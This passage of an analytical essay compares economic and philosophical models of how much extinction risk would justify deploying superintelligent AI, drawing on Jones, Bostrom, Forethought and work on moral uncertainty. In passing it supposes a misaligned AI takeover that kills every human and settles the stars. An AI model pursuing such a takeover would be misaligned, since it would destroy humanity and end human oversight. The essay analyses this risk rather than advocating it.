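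If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss from the first year of use is 12 per cent of consumption, which exceeds the gain. The planner should then never use the AI, whichever of the three functions is right. Under log utility, a small change in a guess about risk can change the answer from 40 years of use to none. These results assume average consumption. With a gamma of 2, people who consume half the average would still want to run the AI for about five years at the higher risk.

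### Why ordinary growth lowers the cutoff

Jones's richer model treats deployment as a single decision with a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes unlimited, which Jones calls a singularity. In both cases 1 per cent of people die each year, and the planner discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year after allowing for births. Utility t years from now therefore has a weight of e^(−0.02t).

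The weighted average of a person's annual utility shows what each path is worth:

| Path of consumption | Log | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grows 2% a year | 7 | 6.5 | 6.33 |
| Grows 10% a year | 11 | 6.83 | 6.45 |
| Unlimited at once | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With a gamma of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the risk cutoff is 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9 per cent. With a gamma of 3, it is 1.9 per cent. A singularity raises these cutoffs only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent, because 10 per cent growth already brings utility most of the way to its upper bound.

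The singularity cutoffs are lower than the 14.3 and 7.7 per cent above because ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling. Jones's formula separates the two effects. The cutoff is

1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/R),

where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, g is ordinary growth and R is the total discount rate, including mortality. The first fraction is the cutoff against constant consumption. Since g and R are both 2 per cent here, the second fraction is one half if gamma is 2 and one third if gamma is 3.

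With log utility, the cutoff for growth of 10 per cent is 36 per cent. Jones's table instead uses a gamma of 1.01, which gives cutoffs of 35 per cent for the same growth and 93 per cent for a singularity. Utility is technically bounded at that gamma, but its ceiling is 106, almost 18 times the utility of a year today. The low cutoffs at gammas of 2 and 3 therefore come from their low ceilings, not simply from the existence of a bound. Jones finds it unappealing that, with a gamma of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable for a singularity, and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

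### When AI also saves lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Utility function | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma of 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Gamma of 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
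| Gamma of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Lower mortality has a large effect because it adds years of life, and the model sets no limit on their total value. With a total discount rate of 2 per cent, the future contains the equivalent of 50 years of life for each person alive now. Cutting the rate to 1.5 per cent raises this to 67 years, so the planner could accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction and still expect 50. If AI halved mortality without raising growth, the cutoff with a gamma of 2 would be 26 per cent, so longer lives account for almost all of the 29 per cent.

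Because Jones holds the birth rate constant, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. But the result doesn't depend on this. If a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount, doubling their lifespans doubles total welfare, which justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. A ceiling on total welfare would lower this figure if the future without AI were already close to it.

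Discounting the future less can lower or raise the cutoffs, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. Jones lowers the planner's discount rate, net of births, from 1 to −0.45 per cent. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the cutoff for a singularity falls to 3.1 per cent with a gamma of 2 and 0.9 per cent with a gamma of 3. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so the singularity's benefit is temporary, while extinction is permanent. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent for both gammas.

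The 91 per cent cutoff is very sensitive to the net discount rate. Halving mortality cuts the total discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent, which multiplies the equivalent years of life by 11. If the net discount rate were −0.4 per cent instead of −0.45, the cutoff with a gamma of 2 would be 84 per cent. At −0.5 per cent, successful deployment would have infinite utility, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. A bound on each year's utility can't prevent such recklessness when the number of years has no limit.

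The planner also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 per cent of people as equally bad. This follows from adding up individual utilities, which lets the model satisfy ex ante Pareto. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Jones assumes that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. Suppose instead that it faces a 0.1 per cent annual risk from other causes, which successful AI would remove. For growth of 10 per cent and unchanged mortality, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent with a gamma of 2, and from 1.9 to 6.6 per cent with a gamma of 3. Even a small annual risk matters because it accumulates for as long as people wait.

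Growth may change the background risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) assumes that more consumption creates more danger and that spending on safety reduces it. As Jones summarises the argument, we may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not rich enough to spend much on reducing them. Because of the curvature of utility, extra consumption adds less utility as people get richer and survival becomes more valuable, so they devote a larger share of their resources to safety. Faster growth could then improve the chance of long-run survival even if it raises the risk in the near term.

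Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner later developed this argument, objecting to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If existing technology creates a risk each year, moving through the dangerous stage faster leaves less time for a disaster to happen. For example, a risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to 18 per cent over a century but 9.5 per cent over 50 years. This supports faster growth when the danger depends on how long the stage lasts, but it doesn't support hurrying a deployment whose risk is the same however quickly people reach it. Hurrying would be harmful if it left less time to make the AI safe.

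Spending on safety is an alternative to both delaying AI and deploying it despite the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. People would pay somewhat less, because giving up that much would make each remaining dollar more valuable to them. Jones's 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. It concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified without counting future generations.

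Whether a programme is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the risk. Spending 1 per cent of consumption, or $400 per person, pays off if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 1 in 25,000. Effective research should meet this threshold easily, but someone still has to show that the research is effective.

### How well anyone knows the risk

The planner needs a more accurate estimate of the probability of catastrophe when the ceiling on utility is lower. Under log utility, the planner favours deployment for growth of 10 per cent whether the estimated risk is 5 or 20 per cent. With a gamma of 3, the planner must be able to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

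Current evidence is not that precise, even for existing systems. In an October 2026 review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. More capable future systems would lack that protection. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

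### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes it central to a model that measures benefits in years of life. He asks when launching AI that far exceeds human abilities would be best for people who are already alive. The calculation excludes future generations.

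Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, people alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, and failure kills everyone at once, launching gives a longer life expectancy when

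(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so the cutoff is about 97 per cent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the cutoff is 98.6 per cent. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years and doesn't improve the quality of life, it is 33 per cent.

Utility in this version is the number of years, so it has no upper bound. A life expectancy of 14,000 years would raise the cutoff to 99.7 per cent.

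### Discounting and concave utility

Discounting limits the value of a long life without capping its length. At 3 per cent a year, the 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18 years and the 1,400-year one about 33, which is close to the value of living forever. This lowers the cutoff from 97 to 44 per cent. But discounting doesn't limit how good each year can be. If life after the launch is twice as good, the cutoff rises to 72 per cent.

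Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns to quality-weighted, discounted years of life. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. To reflect this, the main calculations use a CRRA function with a gamma of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value longer lives. Utility is then proportional to the number of years raised to the power 0.74. A person with this function would accept at most a 40 per cent risk of death to double their years, so they would refuse the coin toss.

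This function has no upper bound because its gamma is below 1. That gamma can't be compared directly with Jones's gammas of 2 and 3, which describe consumption in a single year. The function lowers the cutoff from 72 to 61 per cent. As a check, Bostrom also tries a bounded function, the exponential, which gives a cutoff of 69 per cent. The exponential's ceiling corresponds to about 250 discounted years of life at today's quality, but successful superintelligence offers only 65. The function is nearly straight over that range, so the check provides little evidence of how a low bound would affect the cutoff.

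A low bound on utility matters most when future years are not discounted. Suppose someone would accept a risk of at most 10 per cent to double a remaining lifespan of 40 years. Under a CRRA function that fits this judgement, the highest acceptable risk for a remaining lifespan of 1,400 years is 42 per cent, and it rises further for longer lives. Under an exponential function that fits the same judgement, no lifespan could justify a risk above 11 per cent. These functions are hard to tell apart using studies of ordinary lifespans, although they imply very different acceptable risks for superintelligence.

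Bostrom discusses a stricter bound, the "full cup" view that living much beyond seventy adds little to a person's life. This view removes most of the benefit of longer life and would make the best launch date considerably later. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that old age seems unappealing because of illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live at 80, but little evidence of how valuable a thousandth year would be.

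### Waiting for AI to become safer

If research steadily reduces the risk of a failed launch, the choice is no longer between now and never. Waiting a year lets the risk fall, but about 2.5 per cent of the people alive today die before they can benefit. In the version without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is annual mortality before the launch (1/40), m₁ is annual mortality afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen at a risk of 19 per cent. Someone who starts with a risk of 20 per cent should therefore wait only eight months, and someone who starts at 50 per cent should wait about nine years.

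The table shows how the assumptions change the result. The last three columns give the risk at the best launch date when the initial risk is 80 per cent.

| What counts | Cutoff for now or never | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |
| Years discounted at 3% | 44% | 37% | 15% | 3.2% |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 72% | 61% | 25% | 5.3% |
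| The same, with a gamma of 0.26 | 61% | 58% | 21% | 4.2% |

The speed of safety progress matters more than the shape of the utility function. When research halves the risk every year, waiting a few years is worthwhile, and in every version of the model it is best to launch at a risk of about 3 to 5 per cent. When progress is very slow, people would die before the AI became much safer, so launching is worthwhile even at a risk of more than a third, with or without discounting.

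Progress might also speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after the AI becomes available, then 25 per cent for a year, and 5 per cent or less after that. An initial risk of 20 per cent then justifies a pause of 1.3 years, which reduces the risk to about 10 per cent. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully.

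Tests help only if decision-makers act on the results. Bostrom models a test that the AI fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. Such a test can identify a terrible system, but it can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. Adding it improves expected utility by less than 4 per cent in all eight scenarios, though Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

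### Objections to the timing model

Much of the criticism focused on the 97 per cent figure. In the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the figure shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that the later calculations include considerations the simple one leaves out. This is a fair description of the argument, but the paper's table labels these cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages the interpretation he rejects.

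One commenter noted that the simple model would equally support killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that appalling, yet the commenter considered it better than a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the certain killing would leave people with very unequal lives. A bounded function of total welfare would also rank the certain loss above the gamble, even without counting later generations, because it penalises risks that people share.

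The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects more generally to counting only people alive now. *Full speed ahead!* describes Bostrom's statement of this limit as a "deniability clause" that would let him disown reckless policies his paper encourages. Forum critics added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom responded that he would not necessarily endorse the view overall, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethical theory, and that philosophers normally work out what each part implies.

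Even a modest concern for later generations would delay the launch considerably. A commenter recalculated the model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. This would reduce their life expectancy from about 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on giving later generations no weight.

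Critics also say that the model replaces what people want with a measure of how long and how well they live. People may want their children to flourish, or humanity to continue, more than they want an extra thousand years. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may favour delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may favour speed for their grandparents'. Häggström replies that this omits people who don't yet exist. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, either they already have more than 99 per cent of the utility that a 1,000-year life would give them, or they care about something other than their own lifespans.

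Other medical advances may also let people live much longer. Bostrom calculates that if they cut mortality to the same low level as superintelligence would, and did so before its launch, longer pauses would be best. In the scenario above with an initial risk of 95 per cent, the pause grows from about 6 years to 25. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, which one critic considers a serious omission. Another notes that a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude, whereas in the model failure ends everyone's life. Giving weight to such outcomes would lower every cutoff.

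Häggström's last objection is about consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a launch would impose the operation on everyone. He thinks a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing this. Bostrom told forum critics that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but the analysis also shows why it matters who decides. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. No single date is best for everyone, so a developer who picks one is also choosing whose interests to favour.

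## Ranking AI deployment by the value of the long-run future

Bostrom's timing model supports deploying AI quickly because people alive today die while they wait. If future generations count equally, the welfare lost through those deaths is a tiny part of the total. Suppose a civilisation that deploys AI successfully will flourish for a billion years. Starting a year later loses about a billionth of its value, so someone who maximises expected total welfare should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. For a reduction of one percentage point, they should accept a delay of up to ten million years. In a 2003 paper that Forethought quotes, Bostrom concluded that for such people, reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

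This argument is about when to deploy AI, and linear total utilitarianism has very different implications if the only alternative is never to deploy it. Forethought estimates that humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. If humanity could settle the other galaxies only with AI, a linear total utilitarian would accept any risk of extinction up to 99.999999995 per cent in order to deploy it. The same person could therefore wait ten million years to remove one percentage point of risk, but still prefer almost certain extinction to giving up AI permanently.

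### A simple model of when to deploy

A simple model of deployment risk shows when the waiting should end. It makes three assumptions:

- While humanity waits, it faces a background risk of extinction from threats such as bioweapons and nuclear war.
- Developers can build a superintelligent system at any time. If its goals match ours, humanity achieves its full potential and the background risk ends. If they don't, humanity goes extinct.
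- The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome.

That chance is the probability of surviving until deployment multiplied by the probability that deployment then succeeds. Waiting improves it as long as the probability of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk takes away. If the background risk is δ a year and the deployment risk shrinks at a constant rate λ, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk has fallen to

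δ/(δ + λ).

| Background risk per year | Deployment risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 1.4% |

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the deployment risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait 29 years before deploying AI, which raises the chance of the good outcome from 80 to 96 per cent. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait in Bostrom's model for people already alive was only eight months, because those people died at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year during the delay.

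In the model, it is always best to deploy the AI eventually, however dangerous it is, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the long run. This risk also limits how long any improvement in safety could be worth waiting for. If deploying today would have an 80 per cent chance of success, a wait that humanity has less than an 80 per cent chance of surviving can't be worthwhile. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, that rules out waiting more than 223 years.

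Governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that sees a 1 per cent annual risk of its own destruction would deploy AI once the deployment risk fell to 8.7 per cent, over nine times the best level for humanity. If a published safety technique cut the deployment risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the government would deploy at once. Without the technique, it would wait about three years and then deploy at 8.7 per cent. Publishing the technique would therefore do harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government during those years.

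The shape of the utility function makes no difference in this model. There are only two final outcomes, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the good one will choose the same date. A bound matters when good futures differ in size, for example when a world without AI could last a long time and be fairly good.

### When survival is nearly all that matters

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought tests the rule with a hypothetical case in which terrorists could soon be able to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5 per cent worse from then on. Maxipok favours the government, even though expected value is higher without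 it (0.99 rather than 0.95, if the future is otherwise worth 1).

*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and let the action change them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁. The change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. For the world government, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Maxipok is a good guide only if the second part is usually small.

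If utility has a low ceiling, the loss of utility from lower welfare would be small. Suppose the government removes a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would leave zero welfare, but lowers total welfare by 5 per cent. Let utility be 1 − e^(−x/L), where x is total welfare and L sets how quickly utility approaches its ceiling. If the future would otherwise have a total of 4L, expected utility is 0.972 without the government and 0.978 with it, so the government becomes the better option. This holds whenever the total would be above about 2.8L.

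More generally, if every surviving civilisation reaches at least 5L, even the poorest has at least 99.3 per cent of the maximum utility. Replacing its future with the best imaginable one adds less than 0.7 per cent of the maximum, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 1 per cent. A decision about deploying AI would then depend almost entirely on how deployment changes the risk of extinction, and very little on what people could do with the technology.

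Forethought doubts that a bound justifies this, partly because the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. Suppose the smallest surviving future is worth one Common-sense utopia, and everything humanity has already secured is worth a thousandth of one. Then L must be at most about 0.33 utopias for the smallest future to reach 95 per cent of the ceiling, and at least about 0.0014 for half or more of the ceiling to remain to be gained. If some surviving civilisations achieve only a hundredth of a utopia, the upper limit falls to 0.0033 and the range almost disappears. The arguments for a bound give no reason to think the ceiling lies in this range.

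Forethought adds that most surviving futures score near the maximum only if the bound meets two conditions besides having the right height. It must apply to the difference humanity makes, and to the balance of good and bad rather than to each separately. Earlier sections described the problems with both conditions.

People may also divide the future among themselves. If value has a ceiling, one group with good values and a small share of the stars could bring the total close to the maximum, provided the other groups don't create much that is bad. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) identifies threats as a particular concern. A group could threaten to create suffering unless another group hands over resources, and some such threats might be carried out. If carrying them out uses even a small but meaningful share of resources, someone with a bounded view can expect most survivors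 to do well only if the view nets bad things against good ones and doesn't give the bad much more weight.

If people can prevent such threats, trade can satisfy bounded views with few resources. One group could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while another used every other galaxy to maximise total welfare, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. A person with a bounded view therefore has reason to care about preventing extortion and stopping any single group from taking everything, as well as about survival. Both goals depend partly on how people deploy AI, because a small group that controlled the first very powerful systems might have no need to trade.

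A low ceiling could also make an AI takeover seem less bad. Forethought points out that AI could kill every human without ending the civilisation that humans began. If the AI settled all 10^22 reachable star systems and used only one in a trillion for something as good as Common-sense utopia, there would still be ten billion utopias. This would be a loss of almost everything on a linear view, but it would rank near the top on a view with a low ceiling, provided the AI created little suffering. So someone who adopts a low ceiling to be cautious about AI also needs to consider what would follow the catastrophe.

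### One choice under every rule

The rules in earlier sections rank the same options differently. Suppose waiting, which here means never deploying, gives a future worth 1 for certain, and deploying gives a future worth 10 with probability 0.75 and extinction, worth 0, with probability 0.25.

| Rule | Score for waiting | Score for deploying | Verdict | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 1 | 7.5 | Deploy | 90% |
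| Linear, ignoring 1% at each end | 1 | 7.55 | Deploy | 89% |
| Stochastic dominance, wide background | No score | No score | Deploy | 85% |
| Linear, with r(q) = q² | 1 | 5.63 | Deploy | 68% |
| Hard cap at 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Deploy | 50% |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.5 | 0.68 | Deploy | 45% |
| Exponential, L = 1 | 0.632 | 0.750 | Deploy | 37% |
| Exponential, L = 1, with r(q) = q² | 0.632 | 0.562 | Wait | 20% |
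| Exponential, L = 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.750 | Wait | 14% |

(The dominance row uses the background from the earlier example, with a 95 per cent chance of lying within 30 good futures of its centre.)

A bound on utility rules out the most extreme gambles, but most of the bounded functions still rank deployment above waiting, despite the 25 per cent risk of extinction. With the exponential function, waiting is better only if L is below about 0.72, which gives the safe future more than 75 per cent of the maximum utility.

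The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the exponential with L = 1, where the cutoff is 36.8 per cent.

| Input | Cutoff if halved | Cutoff if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the successful future (10) | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| L (1) | 13.5% | 60.4% |
| Value of the safe future (1) | 60.7% | 13.5% |

On this view, the ranking depends most on how close the safe future is to the utility ceiling, which depends on both L and the value of waiting. It is therefore essential to know how good life could be without AI. The size of the potential gain hardly matters, so estimates of how many galaxies AI could help us reach are almost irrelevant.

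Risk weights within Buchak's suggested limit of reasonable caution can make waiting better only if utility is already bounded. When L = 1, r(q) = q^1.6 is enough, but linear utility would require r(q) = q^8, far beyond the q^2.58 that fits her limit.

If the bound applies only to each person's yearly utility, the kind of improvement also matters. Ten times as many equally good lives would still leave the cutoff at 90 per cent. If the same people instead consume ten times as much, the cutoff falls to 13 per cent under Jones's function with a gamma of 2, and waiting is better.

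Using a single value of 10 for success also ignores how much successful futures might differ. Suppose success is equally likely to lead to 20 or to 0.1. The average is still about 10, so the linear ranking doesn't change. But with L at 1, those futures have an average exponential utility of only 0.55, which is below the 0.63 for waiting. Deployment would then rank below waiting under the exponential function even if it carried no risk of extinction. Forethought gives a reason to expect large differences, which is that one serious failure can spoil an otherwise excellent future. If the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as how well people treat digital minds, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average value is only about 0.03.

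The cautious verdicts also depend on waiting being safe. With L at 0.5, deploying is better if waiting carries an extinction risk of more than about 13 per cent. As L gets smaller, the decision depends increasingly on which option has the better chance of survival.

Nearly all the disagreement between the rules in the table disappears if humanity can wait for the AI to become safer. If the deployment risk starts at 25 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it is 8.7 per cent after ten years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the overall chance of getting the future worth 10 is then about 90 per cent. Every rule in the table ranks waiting ten years and then deploying above both deploying now and never deploying. So when waiting makes the AI safer, the quality of safety research matters more than the shape of the utility function, which matters most when waiting brings no further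 safety.

### Averaging theories of value

Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and a decision-maker may give some credence to several. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) discusses the most widely proposed method, maximising expected choice-worthiness. For each option, one multiplies the strength of the reasons for it on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results.

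The method needs a common scale, which the theories don't supply. Halving average welfare to quadruple the population is worse according to average utilitarianism and better according to total utilitarianism. Neither theory determines whether making this change if average utilitarianism is true would be a worse mistake than rejecting it if total utilitarianism is true. Comparing a bounded utility function with an unbounded one raises the same problem, because multiplying either by any positive number doesn't change how it ranks prospects.

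One natural solution is to assume that the theories agree on the value of some familiar change, such as a small improvement to a nearly empty world. For the linear function and the exponential with L at 0.5, both curves then have a slope of 1 at zero. Deploying is better by 6.5 units on the linear view, and waiting is better by 0.057 units on the bounded view. A credence of 0.9 per cent in the linear view is therefore enough to favour deployment. If the successful future were worth a million, a credence of one in 13 million would be enough.

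If the prize can grow without limit, even a tiny credence in the linear theory can outweigh the bounded theory, because no loss under the bounded theory can be larger than that theory's whole range. A different common scale wouldn't help because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, any positive weight on an unbounded function leaves the sum unbounded.

Forethought describes a further difficulty with uncertainty about how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. Someone may find a ratio of 1,000 less likely than a ratio of 10, but a ratio of 100,000 is hardly a hundred times less likely than 1,000. If the ratio keeps growing faster than credence falls, ever more extreme views dominate the average across views, which has no finite value, as in the St Petersburg game. The same could happen with views that differ only in where they place the upper bound on value, so a person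 who is certain that value is bounded, but very unsure where the bound lies, might still have an unbounded expected value.

### Normalising by range or variance

Range normalisation gives each theory the same distance between the best and the worst possible outcome. In the deployment choice, that sets extinction at 0 and the successful future at 1 on both views. Deploying is then better than waiting by 0.65 on the linear view, while waiting is better by 0.115 on the bounded view, so favouring deployment requires a credence of 15 per cent in the linear view. If the prize is worth a million instead of ten, the required credence falls only to 13 per cent.

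This method stops the unbounded theory from dominating, but only by shrinking that theory's units whenever the best possible outcome gets better. That leads to the problem with astronomical discoveries described in the section on the height of the bound. If there is no best outcome, the range is infinite and the method can't give the unbounded theory a definite scale.

Variance normalisation instead gives each theory the same spread around its average. Suppose 30 per cent of the futures under consideration end in extinction, 69 per cent are Common-sense utopias and 1 per cent are the best feasible future.

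| | Unbounded view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.099 | 0.37 |
| Gap from extinction to the best future, in standard deviations | 10 | 2.7 |

On the unbounded view, nearly all futures score about 0, and the rare best future scores far higher. After normalising by variance, the gap between extinction and that future is almost four times as large on the unbounded view as on the bounded one. The unbounded view therefore has more influence over gambles on the best future, but its influence is limited because the gap grows more slowly than the future's rarity. If the best future made up 0.01 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent, it would be a hundred times rarer, but the gap on the unbounded view would be only ten times larger, at about 100 standard deviations.

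MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalisation. They try two ways of making precise the idea that each theory should have an "equal say", and find that variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions each time. They also argue for measuring the spread across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each decision is, rather than across the options in one decision. Measuring it within each decision can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would also give every theory the same stakes in a choice between two options, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence would always win.

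The choice of scale can reverse a decision. In the earlier comparison of a cautious and an ambitious option, giving all three views the same gap between extinction and the best feasible future strongly favoured caution. Giving them the same gap between the worst and best feasible futures favours the ambitious option, with an average score of 0.17 against 0.14. Forethought reports that equalising the views' variance puts the cautious option only slightly ahead, while comparing the views in pairs makes the ambitious option far better. It draws no firm conclusion about which method is right, but suggests that under the most plausible methods, the unbounded view should usually have more influence when every option is better than extinction.

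That is some reason to trust a cautious conclusion less if it rests only on a low upper bound on value. The reason is weaker when failure could be worse than extinction, because the methods then also differ in how much weight they give to views that put no limit on how bad suffering can be.

### Choosing without a common scale

My Favourite Theory, Gustafsson and Torpman's rule of following only the most probable theory, needs no common scale, but its verdict depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone gives 40 per cent credence to linear utility, 30 per cent to an exponential with L at 0.5 and 30 per cent to one with L at 0.6. Waiting is better under both exponentials, so this person is 60 per cent confident that they should wait. If they followed the rule, they would still deploy, because linear utility is the most probable single theory. If they counted the two exponentials as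 versions of one theory, they would wait.

Another position, which Beckstead and Thomas associate with the philosopher Brian Weatherson, is that there may be no interesting rules about how preferences should reflect uncertainty about values. This avoids the argument for recklessness, but it doesn't help someone who must decide about AI without knowing which theory is true.

A third approach is bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* treats the theories like parties to a negotiation and applies a solution from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, Nash's solution takes each theory's gain over what that theory would get if negotiations failed, raises the gain to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. It selects the option with the highest product. Multiplying all of a theory's gains by ten would multiply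 every option's product by the same factor, so the choice doesn't depend on the units the theory uses.

If the only options are deploying and waiting, and a breakdown would give each theory its less preferred option, the product is highest for a lottery that deploys with a probability equal to one's credence in the linear view. Someone equally confident in the two views would toss a coin. No one who maximises expected utility would strictly prefer that lottery to both of its outcomes, so this method violates the independence axiom. An improbable theory can also still sometimes dominate, because a theory that loses very little from a breakdown has a strong bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the approach has many of the features its supporters hoped for, but that averaging with a suitable normalisation has them too. They leave open which is better.

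In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version that first divides a person's resources among the theories in proportion to credence and then lets representatives of those theories bargain. This suits a charity budget, where 10 per cent of the money can be spent according to a theory held with 10 per cent credence. It is harder to apply to AI, because a civilisation can't expose only a tenth of itself to a dangerous system.

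If a deployment succeeds, people can divide the future that follows. The trade in *Convergence and Compromise* could then satisfy someone's bounded and linear views almost completely, because a small share is enough for the bounded view. This makes success better on both views, but it doesn't settle how much risk to take to achieve it, since a failed deployment would leave nothing to share.
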